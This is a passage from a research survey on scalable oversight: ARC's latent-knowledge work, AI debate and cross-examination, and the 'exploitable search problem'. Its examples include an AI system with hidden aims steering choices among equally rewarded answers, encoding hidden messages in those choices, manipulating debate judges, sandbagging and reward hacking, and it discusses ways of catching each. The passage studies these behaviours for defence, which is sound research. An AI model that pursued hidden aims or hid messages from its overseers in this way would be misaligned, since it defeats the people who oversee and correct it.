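Christiano later marked the post as superseded by *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. In the report, ARC runs a similar contest between a "builder", who proposes training methods, and a "breaker", who looks for cases where they fail. ARC considers richer training data and then ways of pushing a model towards honest answers, and concludes that none is sufficient in the worst case. It treats the mismatch between the two pictures of the world as a crucial part of the problem.

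One strategy in ARC's *ELK prize results* uses two worlds that look the same on camera. In one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The correct answer to "Is the diamond safe?" differs between the two worlds, but a model that predicts human answers must give the same answer in both, so trainers could reward a model for giving different answers. However, a model could earn that reward without answering correctly, by varying its answers with some irrelevant detail that the camera doesn't show.

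### Honest answers in research since 2025

The 2021 posts were early attempts, and much of their detail was expected to fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up the aim. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, says the team will initially focus on training honest AI systems with scalable oversight, using both theory and evidence from training. The plan still depends on people, because a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, relies on their judgments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has to assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough across the relevant questions. This part of the argument fails if people are systematically wrong about some of those questions.

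AISI lists systematic human error as a major open problem for debate. One idea is to assume that people are wrong about some small fraction of questions, without knowing which, and to report uncertainty if that many errors could change the outcome. Suppose a conclusion rests on a simple majority of 100 human judgments, of which up to two may be wrong. Two errors could reverse a result of 51 to 49, so the system should report uncertainty, but they couldn't reverse a result of 80 to 20. This approach requires a trustworthy upper limit on the number of mistakes, though nobody has to find them.

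*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using what people believe to interpret their feedback. Suppose someone praises the answer "Ana and Ben" because she thinks the key register is complete, and the trainers know that she never saw Chen copy a key. Her praise is then evidence that she wants a complete list of key holders, but not that this list is complete. A model trained on that interpretation could learn to include Chen, whereas a model trained to match her approval would learn to leave him out. The analysis is theoretical, and in practice the method would depend on a good account of what the person believes.

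*Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes an AI assistant that would help people check other systems and make part of the translation visible. The assistant would turn a question in ordinary language into a model of the world written in Python, then produce data that fit the model. A person could run the code and examine the results. In the server room example, someone who saw that the program had no variable for the time of day might notice that it left out the nightly restart. The person would still have to judge whether the program captured the question, and could miss the same things in the code as in the building.

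## How does debate settle whether two answers are the same?

A debate judge often has to decide whether a phrase that a debater relies on still means what it meant in an earlier round, and rarely has to compare two finished answers. Barnes and colleagues ran into the problem of shifting meanings in 2019, when they had people debate short physics puzzles. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a worse one by any means available. The team wanted judges who didn't know the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading. But when the debaters wrote freely, even smart judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer.

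The team therefore had the debaters argue in each round about one disputed claim from the round before, until the claim was small enough for the judge to check. An argument for a false conclusion must contain a false claim or a bad inference, which the honest debater can attack. This only works if each claim keeps its meaning from one round to the next.

### Counting the primes up to 10

In an example from the team's rules, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, which makes five. Each step is right or wrong depending on whether "between" includes 5.

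| "Between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Do the two counts add up to the primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | Yes (2, 3, 5) | Yes (5, 7) | No, 5 counts twice |
| Only the upper end | Yes (2, 3, 5) | No (only 7) | Yes |
| Only the lower end | No (only 2, 3) | Yes (5, 7) | Yes |
| Neither end | No (only 2, 3) | No (only 7) | No, 5 is missing |

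Every row must contain a mistake, because the conclusion is false. But the debater can switch rows depending on which step the opponent disputes. If the opponent disputes that there are two primes between 5 and 10, the debater can say that "between" includes both ends. If the opponent disputes the addition, the debater can say that it includes only the upper end.

The judge can't rule against everyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too, especially when they have only 250 characters for an argument. In a case this simple, the honest debater could ask what "between" means. Resolving the ambiguity was harder in the physics debates. One debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble in a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, its displacement does increase.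 But water spills only if the total displacement of the ice and trapped air increases, and it doesn't. Honest debaters could try to explain this to the judge, but that didn't work reliably.

### Asking an earlier copy

*Cross-examination* lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. It works like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims.
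2. The honest debater picks something the opponent has written and asks a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of the opponent answers. The copy knows only what the opponent knew right after writing those words.
4. The honest debater may ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which reply to show the judge.
5. The honest debater uses the reply to decide which step to attack. If the opponent contests the objection, it becomes the topic of the next round.
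6. When nobody contests anything further, or the rounds run out, the judge decides who won the last round. The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so anyone who has clearly lied or misled loses.

In the example about primes, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That is the second row of the table, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two primes in this range. If the copy had included both ends, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

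The copy can't adjust its answer to the attack because it doesn't know which step the honest debater will choose. If copies answer at random, giving each of two readings half the time, ten questions will produce both readings with probability 1 − 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 99.8%, and the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If they give one of the readings only a tenth of the time, ten questions will reveal the inconsistency only about 65% of the time.

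A copy may also refuse to answer, or say the question makes no sense. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the refusal. Barnes and colleagues reason that nobody can build an argument without making specific claims, though they accept that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still win.

In theory, cross-examination makes debate more powerful. Irving and colleagues had shown that ideal debaters can convince a judge with limited computing power of the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps a very long time. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long even to write down. The argument assumes that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows. One reader objected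 that two copies could spend their thinking time on different things and so know different things. A possible remedy is to let the debaters share the model's internal computations, but nobody in the discussion was sure of the details.

### "Dog" and "canine"

People can't copy themselves, so the researchers devised a version for two teams of two, which they had not yet tested. Suppose Alice debates Bob while their partners wait outside. Bob may write notes about what he means, which Alice can read but the judge can't. If Alice suspects Bob has changed the meaning of something he wrote earlier, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes up to that point and answers the question Bob has just answered. Alice's partner reads the whole debate, sees both answers, and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

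A commenter asked what should happen if the two answers are the same or differ only in style. Alice's partner would still guess right half the time by luck, so a team that expects to lose should challenge at once. If Alice thinks she has a 30% chance of winning, a baseless challenge raises it to 50%. The commenter considered this a fatal flaw. To prevent it, we could require five partners to guess right independently, which would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. But if Bob really has changed his meaning and each partner has a 90% chance of spotting it, all five will spot it only 59% of the time.

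According to the same discussion, the guess is meant to treat "dog" from Bob and "canine" from his partner as the same reply when the difference is irrelevant and as different replies when it matters. Comparing the words can't do this. The difference is irrelevant if the dispute is whether a dog or a cat left some tracks, but it matters if the dispute is whether a neighbour's dog or a wolf killed a sheep, because a wolf is also a canine. In the second dispute, retreating from "dog" to "canine" would help Bob a lot, but Alice's partner would have a good chance of spotting it.

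So the judge needs a relation that depends on the dispute. We can call two replies the same for a given dispute if swapping them doesn't change whether any disputed step is right. In the example about primes, one copy might say that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and *at most* 10, and another might say greater than 5 and *less than* 10. These sets differ only in the number 10, which isn't prime, so the counts and the addition are unaffected, and it would be unfair to call the debater inconsistent. In a debate about even numbers, the same two replies would conflict, because 10 is even.

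In any one dispute, two answers count as the same if they agree on a list of follow-up questions that the debaters write as they go. This is an equivalence relation, but the list changes each round, so two answers that matched in round two may no longer match in round four. A judge therefore can't permanently settle that "dog" means "canine". The debaters also have an interest in what counts as relevant. As another comment points out, a debater caught in a contradiction will start arguing that the point doesn't matter.

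### Retreating to yes or no

In a simpler proposed test, Alice must ask a yes-or-no question, and she wins if Bob and his partner answer differently. Nobody has to decide whether "dog" matches "canine", and Alice doesn't need a partner.

This has several drawbacks. Alice could ask a question so obscure, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, that two honest people might well answer differently. Bob and his partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. Alice might prevent this by asking questions where "yes" helps her case, or the rules could randomly negate a question for either Bob or his partner. But then she can only ask questions that are easy to reverse.

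The most important drawback is that a yes-or-no answer reveals little. In a word-guessing game, Bob can cheat by waiting until the end to choose a word that fits everything he has said. If his partner had to name the word from Bob's notes, Bob would need to write one down and stick to it. A yes-or-no question such as "Is there a word in your notes?" doesn't force him to, because he can write in the notes that his partner should pretend there is one.

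We could also restrict the main question to yes or no and assign each debater a side, so that nobody has to compare their answers before the debate. Debaters who choose their own answers may choose the same one, which leaves nothing to debate and nothing for the models to learn. One suggestion is to discard matching answers and draw new ones, with a person or a program deciding what counts as a match. If both debaters are the same model and agree 95% of the time, this takes 20 draws on average for each usable debate. The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested a more radical solution: the debaters defend answers to two unrelated questions and the judge decides who defended theirs better, so nobody needs to know whether the answers are the same or even whether they conflict.

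With a yes-or-no question, however, the best answer may be "it depends". In the discussion of the OpenAI experiments, someone gave the example "Are viruses alive?" Biologists have mostly stopped looking for a yes or no and describe what viruses do instead. The judge could declare a tie, but a tie doesn't help when somebody has to choose between two actions.

### What did the asker mean?

Debaters can also disagree about what a question means. Cross-examination suggests a definition, which the team gives in one of its replies in the discussion. Suppose we take a snapshot of the asker at the moment of writing the question. The question means whatever the snapshot would say it means if asked. For "Who can open the server room?", we might ask the snapshot whether the caretaker counts, and whether "can" means having a key or having permission. The snapshot's answers would settle some of the ambiguities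 that made careful writers disagree.

The definition has a problem when the asker doesn't know something that the meaning depends on. Garrabrant had pointed out that a debate about a yes-or-no question can in principle answer any question, if we ask something like "Should I eat whatever you think I should eat tonight?" Suppose the debater thinks the asker should eat potatoes. We can't tell from the snapshot whether the question is then equivalent to "Should I eat potatoes tonight?", because the asker doesn't know what the debater thinks.

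We can get around this by asking, "If I think you should eat potatoes, is your question equivalent to 'Should I eat potatoes tonight?'" The snapshot can answer "yes." The two questions have different meanings when we consider all possible worlds, but the same meaning when we consider only the worlds in which the debater recommends potatoes. The snapshot can determine how the questions compare in each world, but not which world is actual. The reply suggests that this trick works only if the question refers to a single debater's beliefs.

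The definition is more convincing for questions that debaters write during a debate than for the one that starts it. A debater's snapshot usually knows what the debater meant. The person who starts a debate often ultimately wants to know what to do, and may not have considered the cases that decide it. For example, someone who asks who can open the server room has probably never considered whether the answer should include everyone if the lock opens for anyone at three in the morning. Two snapshots might honestly give different answers to that. The reply leaves open whether a question's meaning can include things the asker didn't know at the time.

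### Answers with a degree of error

So far, we have treated an answer as either right or wrong once we know what it means. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a more general model. A function τ(*q*, *a*, *w*) gives a non-negative number that measures how far the answer *a* to a question *q* is from the truth in a world *w*. Zero means the answer is correct, and larger numbers mean it is worse. For "Which restaurant should I go to?", τ could measure how dissatisfied the asker would be at the restaurant named in the answer.

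The denotation of a pair is then the set of worlds where τ is zero, but τ also measures how bad an answer is in the other worlds. Two answers are equally good in a world if they have the same τ there. If the true probability of rain is 0.6, the answers 0.5 and 0.7 are equally good because each is off by 0.1. They are still different answers, because in a world where the probability is 0.5, the first is right and the second is off by 0.2.

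Kovařík and Carey call a debate design truth-promoting if the winning answer always has τ = 0 when both debaters play as well as possible. They study this in a simple game where the answer is a number from 0 to 1. The debaters take turns revealing single facts about the world, and the judge combines the facts into an estimate. The further a debater's answer is from the estimate, the more points they lose and the more their opponent gains.

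Whoever speaks last has an advantage. Suppose a coin toss decides the order, and the estimate will end up at 0.7 if the debater with the higher answer speaks last and at 0.3 if the debater with the lower answer does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are then exactly those from 0.3 to 0.7, and that they all have the same expected score. If one debater says 0.3 and the other 0.7, whoever speaks last wins by 0.4 points, so each has an expected score of zero. If the truth is 0.4, the two answers still have equal expected scores, even though the first is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.3. Kovařík and Carey recommend checking how much the result changes when the debaters swap turns, since a large change suggests that the debate isn't tracking the truth.

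If the debate is too short, a wrong answer can be the only good strategy. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of people on a three-person team can open the server room, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The judge thinks each person is as likely to have access as not, and each debater may reveal one fact. Whatever they reveal about two people, the third could still make the number odd or even. The judge's estimate stays at 0.5, so 0.5 is the best answer, although the truth in world AB is 0. If each debater can reveal three facts, either can tell the judge exactly who has access, and 0 wins.

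One objection is that this model removes the problem that cross-examination was meant to solve, because its debaters can only state facts that the judge could check, so they can't be ambiguous or lie. Kovařík and Carey reply that lying would be a bad strategy if the opponent can expose the lie and the judge can test and punish it. They also want to extend the model to broader claims that commit a debater to something. In their example, the debaters argue over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. One says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is the collar of a white cat. They continue until one of them contradicts an earlier claim or says something that the judge can check by looking at one pixel. The judge still has to recognise when two claims are the same because, as Kovařík and Carey note, a program can stop a debater from repeating a sentence but not from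 making the same point in other words.

They also show that the range of equally rewarded answers can shrink to a single best answer. This happens when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, as the items in a list of pros and cons often roughly are. Both debaters then present their strongest evidence, and the order makes no difference. The best answer may still be wrong if the debate ends before they have presented all the important evidence.

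### A judge who prefers another question

All of this assumes that the judge tries to pick the best answer to the question. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* that sufficiently capable debaters could persuade a judge not to do this. For example, if someone asks "What is 2 + 2?", Alice might answer "4" while Bob describes something people could do right away to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and explains why the judge should choose his reply.

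Collman reasons that judges who care about consequences will want to make whatever decision is best for the world, and that with high enough stakes they will put this above their instructions. Very capable debaters always have something important to offer, and it will rarely relate to the question. Bob could add "4" to his reply, but if replies have a maximum length, answering the question leaves him less room for something more valuable.

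Collman agrees that the judge has already read Bob's advice and can follow it while still choosing "4", but says the judge's reason for choosing Bob would be to train the debaters to provide more information like this in future. Collman compares this to someone in a burning building asking when to have lunch. Few people would reward the debater who says "one o'clock" over the one who mentions the fire.

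Another reader argued that if choosing replies that ignore the question is a good idea, there is no problem. If it is a bad idea, a rational judge will refuse, and a judge who doesn't has been manipulated, which is a familiar worry. Collman answers that it will sometimes be a good idea, and that this makes manipulation harder to detect, because when Bob wins without answering, we can't tell whether the judge had a good reason or was tricked.

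This is a serious problem for defining equally good answers as those a judge ranks equally. Collman thinks that restricting the debaters to "yes" and "no" or to multiple choice would mostly solve it in practice, because Bob could not carry out his plan. But reaching an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions is slow, and sometimes the only safe reply is that the question rests on a mistake. Collman also considers a judge who always follows rules, but doubts that such a person exists or that we would want their values to guide the system.

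Collman is over 99% confident that the problem arises for perfect debaters with judges of this kind, but only about 70% confident that it has no trivial fix and that we can't safely ignore it. Only the lower figure matters for training. Perfect debaters may find an overwhelming reason to ignore any question, but real debaters have to find one strong enough to overcome the judge's reluctance to break the rules. Judges who see only one small claim at a time, as in the OpenAI rules, should also be harder to distract.

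### Debate research since 2025

Most recent experiments use tasks where researchers can check answers with a program or an answer key. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests debate on code and logic so that the researchers can check the rewards against the truth. It finds that the judge's verdicts were better when a critic responded to a proposed answer than when the judge heard only one side, but only for three of five pairs of models. The critic made no difference for the other two. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* uses programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and finds that extra rounds of debate helped when debaters had learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

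*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with known answers and left "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check, to future work. According to a summary of the results, when a single model trained directly on a judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. This is encouraging evidence about judges who make mistakes, but deciding whether two freely worded answers are the same poses a different difficulty.

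Theorists have concentrated on a problem that the OpenAI team had listed as the next to work on. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even when it is clear that one of them must be false. Cross-examination helps little, because the opponent can know exactly what each claim means and still not know which is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a new form of debate that mitigates this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues this work and argues that people have to check AI outputs partly because many task descriptions are subjective or vague.

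A few researchers have tested or analysed debates where the difficulty is in the answers themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses subjective questions, on the grounds that anyone who wants to train models by debate should also know how it works on moral and other contested questions. Because these questions have no correct answer, the experiment compares how well models argue for positions they hold and positions they don't, and finds that they are more persuasive when they agree with the position. This may be good for honesty, but a model's beliefs can be wrong, and two models with different beliefs could each be persuasive about a different answer.

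*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) comes closest to the problem of changing meanings. Its concern is that a debate can establish the right proposition while a debater influences how the judge interprets the evidence for it. Suppose a debater reports how reliable Ben's key is. "It has worked 99 times out of 100" and "It has failed once in 100 tries" are true in the same worlds, and a copy under cross-examination would confirm either one without contradiction. But a judge who hears about the failure may be more likely to send the asker to Ana.

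## If several answers are equally good, does it matter which one is given?

For a visitor looking for a meal near the station, Luigi's and the Lotus Garden were equally good answers. Suppose there are four such restaurants and an AI system sends every visitor to Luigi's. Each visitor eats well, and a judge who checks any single reply will find nothing wrong with it. After a thousand visitors, though, the other three restaurants have lost a lot of business. The system may choose Luigi's out of habit or because Luigi's success serves some goal it has, and its rewards would look the same in both cases.

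Hilton, Pfau and Irving of AISI call this the *exploitable search problem* in *Unexploitable search* (2025). It arises when many different outputs for a task earn about the same reward, as often happens in programming and research advice. A system with its own aims can then choose among those outputs to pursue them while still scoring well every time. For example, it might give researchers sound advice about which experiments to run while systematically leaving out things they have overlooked. The paper concerns low-stakes tasks, where no single failure is catastrophic and the harm comes from a pattern across many answers.

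We can measure the freedom to choose among equally good answers in bits. If 1,024 answers would all earn full reward, a free choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That is enough to pass on any three-digit number. A hundred such choices can carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text. A choice made by a fair lottery carries no message.

### The formal statement

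Let X be the set of inputs and Y the set of outputs. A reward function R scores each output *y* for an input *x* with a number R(*x*, *y*) from 0 to 1. An agent A responds to *x* with A(*x*), and its average reward is the mean of R(*x*, A(*x*)) over the inputs it is likely to receive. Finding the best output is usually too hard, so the standard of comparison is an agent A\* whose average reward is close to the highest possible.

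*Unexploitable search* describes the agent's hidden aim in two ways. The agent may want to score well on a secret second reward S, or it may want its choice of *y* to carry a message *z* unrelated to the question. The task is to design a training game in which any agent that plays nearly optimally earns an average reward within some small ε of A\*'s, but cannot do well on S or cannot transmit much of *z*.

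In the restaurant example, R is 1 for all four restaurants, while S might be 1 for Luigi's and 0 for the rest. A system that always says "Luigi's" averages 1 on both, while one that chooses each restaurant equally often averages 1 on R and 0.25 on S. Hilton and colleagues care mostly about S, but the version with messages is convenient because it doesn't require specifying S. They reason that an agent that can't use its choices to carry much information will also struggle to pursue a second reward.

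### Random wording and random content

One remedy is to reward the system for being unpredictable. Some training methods add an entropy bonus, and one family, GFlowNets, aims for a model that produces each solution with a probability proportional to its reward. A model that did this perfectly would name the four restaurants equally often and have no room for a hidden aim. But Hilton and colleagues expect perfection to be unachievable in most cases, and an imperfect model can raise its entropy without becoming any safer, for example by varying the variable names in the code it writes.

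Suppose the system can recommend each of the four restaurants in 256 different wordings, which makes 1,024 accepted answers. If it always recommends Luigi's but picks the wording at random, its answers have 8 of the possible 10 bits of entropy. If it picks the restaurant at random but always uses the same wording, they have only 2 bits. The first approach looks much more random, although it recommends Luigi's to every visitor.

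To randomise over content, trainers have to decide which answers have the same content, and not every relation they might use for grading works here. If answers count as the same when they serve the visitor's decision equally well, all four restaurants fall into one class and there is nothing to randomise. If answers count as the same only when their wording is identical, trainers are back to randomising over the 256 phrasings. Denotational equality works better because it merges paraphrases but keeps the restaurants separate.

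The choice of relation also determines what counts as an even choice. Suppose three of the four restaurants are Italian and the fourth, the Lotus Garden, is Chinese. A system that chooses evenly among restaurants sends a quarter of visitors to the Lotus Garden, while one that chooses evenly between cuisines sends half. A claim that a system is safe because it chooses at random therefore depends on how the answers are grouped.

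Trainers also can't ignore wording completely. Even if a lottery chooses the restaurant, the system could still encode 8 bits of a message in its phrasing. This matters if trainers are worried about hidden messages, but not if they are worried about where the visitors go.

Computer scientists usually force a random choice by picking a random function that turns each output into a string of *k* bits, then accepting only outputs that give all zeros. With 1,024 good answers and *k* = 10, about one is accepted. But finding it by trial and error takes about 1,000 attempts, and each extra bit doubles that number. According to Hilton and colleagues, *k* could be in the thousands for a realistic task such as writing hundreds of lines of code, and no efficient method exists for a *k* that large.

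### The game, move by move

Hilton and colleagues instead propose a zero-sum game, an idea they credit to the researcher David Dalrymple. Alice is the system that answers, and Bob is a second player who tries to catch her out:

1. Bob sees the input and chooses a classifier, a rule that flags some outputs and passes others. He doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an output.
3. If Bob's classifier passes the output, Alice wins.
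4. If the classifier flags it, Bob has to produce another output that scores about as well and that the classifier passes. He wins if he can, and otherwise Alice wins.

Hilton and colleagues call a flagged output "evil", but Bob may flag anything, including Italian restaurants. The fourth move stops him from flagging every good answer, because he would then have no alternative to offer.

Suppose there are four accepted answers, and Bob knows Alice's habits from earlier rounds but not what she will say this time. The table shows how often he wins if he plays as well as he can.

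| How Alice chooses | Bob may flag one answer | Bob may flag as many as he likes |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 100% | 100% |
| Evenly between two of the four | 50% | 100% |
| One answer 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 70% | 90% |
| Evenly among all four | 25% | 75% |

If Bob may flag only one answer, he flags Alice's favourite. If he may flag more, as the rules allow, he flags every answer except the one she gives least often and offers that one himself. Either way, Alice does best by giving each answer equally often. Nobody needs to know what S is, because any consistent preference gives Bob something to flag.

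Hilton and colleagues argue that if computing power is unlimited and each output is either accepted or not, the game has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In this equilibrium, Bob singles out one accepted answer at random, and Alice chooses among all the accepted answers with equal probability.

### When would half the outputs be good?

If each accepted output is equally likely to be chosen, the chance of getting a bad one is the fraction of accepted outputs that are bad. Hilton and colleagues start with the modest goal that Alice's output should be bad no more than half the time. To reach it, they assume that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar reward. This would hold if every bad output were a good one with a few subtle flaws that could be removed without lowering the reward much. They say they would still need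 to define "near".

The argument needs a slightly stronger assumption, that each bad output has a good partner of its own. Suppose the four accepted outputs are a sound program and three versions of it, each with a different flaw. Every bad output is near a good one, but it is the same good one each time, so if Alice chooses evenly among the four, her choice is bad 75% of the time. This could easily happen, since a program can usually go wrong in many ways.

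### What Bob is able to flag

With unlimited computing power, the game has the same result as perfect entropy training, so its advantage has to come from limiting the players. Hilton and colleagues suggest letting Bob use only classifiers he can express as a short prompt. The classifier flags Alice's output if adding the prompt lowers the probability that a language model with no further training assigns to that output.

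For example, Bob's prompt might be "Recommend Chinese food". If this prompt lowers the model's probability of answering "Luigi's" from 25% to 2%, Bob has flagged that answer. "The Lotus Garden" becomes more probable, so it passes. But no short prompt describes an arbitrary replacement of one set of variable names with another, so Bob can't flag that kind of difference and Alice gains nothing by varying it. Hilton and colleagues think training could be exponentially faster than with entropy bonuses if short enough prompts can describe every property that matters for safety.

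The set of prompts therefore defines an equivalence relation. Two answers are equivalent if every prompt leads to the same verdict on both, much as two answers matched earlier when they agreed on a fixed list of follow-up questions. If a harmful answer and a harmless one are equivalent, Alice can always give the harmful one and Bob will never catch her. The safety argument has to assume that no such pair exists. It also has to assume that Bob is trying to win, because he may cooperate with Alice if he shares her hidden aim.

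### Objections in the discussion

One commenter on the post disputed its example about research advice. The commenter argued that if judges would recognise the overlooked problem once somebody pointed it out, they would prefer advice that mentions it, so the two pieces of advice aren't equally good. On this view, a system that leaves the problem out is underperforming on purpose, which is a different and familiar worry. The commenter thought the real difficulty was an output that does well on everything people can check and also subtly serves another aim.

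The reply was that a system may easily find a harmful solution even when nobody can find an argument that would convince a person it is harmful, and that harm can build up over many steps that each look innocent. The commenter accepted neither point as a defence of the original example. This disagreement is about how good the judge is, since a judge that compares answers better leaves fewer ties for a system to exploit.

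#### Rewarding bad outputs

A commenter in the same discussion raised a more damaging objection. A classifier that can detect bad outputs can also be reversed to flag good ones. Suppose only one good output and one bad output earn full reward. If Alice always gives the good one, Bob can flag good outputs, offer the bad one as his alternative, and win every time. Alice's best strategy is then to give the bad output half the time, even if she would never have given it without the game. The commenter could see no way to reduce that rate from half to nearly zero and considered the proposal "sunk".

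The reply on the paper's behalf was that a system choosing in proportion to reward should nearly always give good outputs, so "always be good" would already be close to an even choice. For example, if one in 1,024 accepted outputs is bad, an even choice produces it about 0.1% of the time. The commenter answered that this relies on the ideal randomness that the short prompts were supposed to make unnecessary.

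A later reply distinguished three goals: making Alice cover nearly the full range of reasonable answers, preventing her from repeatedly serving the same hidden aim, and making bad outputs of any kind rare. It conceded that the third goal requires a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden flaws in code. It presented the other two as more promising, because an output that serves many hidden aims at once should look bad.

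The value of the second goal depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a plan succeeds only if Alice makes one particular choice out of four on each of ten questions. If she chooses evenly, the probability that she makes all ten choices is (1/4)¹⁰, or less than one in a million. But if a single bad output is enough to cause the harm and half her outputs are bad, the probability of at least one bad output in ten questions is 99.9%. The game could therefore help against slow, coordinated harm but be useless against a single serious mistake.

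#### Staying close to what people would write

The commenter preferred to keep the system close to human answers. People would take over partway through the system's outputs and continue as effectively and safely as they could. A second model, the imitator, would learn to imitate these continuations, and trainers would penalise the system for diverging from the imitator. The penalty would be the KL divergence, the average of log₂(*p*/*q*) over the system's answers, where *p* is the probability that the system gives to an answer and *q* is the imitator's probability for the same answer.

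Suppose people recommend Luigi's 70% of the time and each of the other three restaurants 10% of the time. A system that always recommends Luigi's receives a penalty of only 0.51 bits, less than the 0.62 bits for a system that chooses evenly among the four. Always recommending a place people mention once in a thousand times would bring a penalty of about 10 bits. The penalty strongly discourages choices people would find strange, as the commenter intended, but it does little to prevent a bias towards a popular answer.

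Those on the authors' side at first took the proposal for another version of the entropy bonus, but withdrew the comparison after reading it in full. They were still concerned that it needs a steady supply of people who are good enough at the task, which they didn't want to assume for AI systems that do research. They said they might prefer the method if such people were cheaply available, and they wanted to see the two methods tested against each other.

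*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) finds a further problem with such penalties. In unfamiliar situations, an imitator is uncertain and gives some probability to actions that the trusted person would never take. A system trained for reward can take these actions to gain reward while staying close to the imitator. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which requires someone to be available.

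### Can a language model choose evenly?

Hilton and colleagues had no experimental results for the proposal when they published it. Their graph comparing the game with entropy penalties uses invented data, as they acknowledge in the caption. In the discussion, they said a convincing test would be to train a model to imitate code with security flaws, then train it on the game and see whether flaws become as rare as they were at the start. The training on the game should not take many more steps than the number of flawed examples. Two lists of research areas for AISI's Alignment Project, published in August 2025, link to the post.

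Experiments on simpler games suggest that current models are poor at choosing evenly without help. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses to an opponent who notices the pattern. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that training models to behave as people want seems to make them easier to exploit in such games.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models on matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. An opponent learned each model's habits from half of its replies and then played against the other half. Compared with equilibrium play, the opponent gained between 15.9% and 56.2%. When the models had access to a randomiser, the gains fell to between −1.5% and 13.7%, and for two models they were indistinguishable from zero. These models had not trained on Hilton and colleagues'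 game, and training on it might teach them to choose more evenly.

Predictable play in matching pennies would make a harmless habit hard to distinguish from a deliberate one, though it isn't itself a sign of a hidden aim. Trainers could supply the randomness by asking the system for a list of good answers and having a separate program pick one. But the system would still write the list, and could leave out a good answer such as the Lotus Garden.
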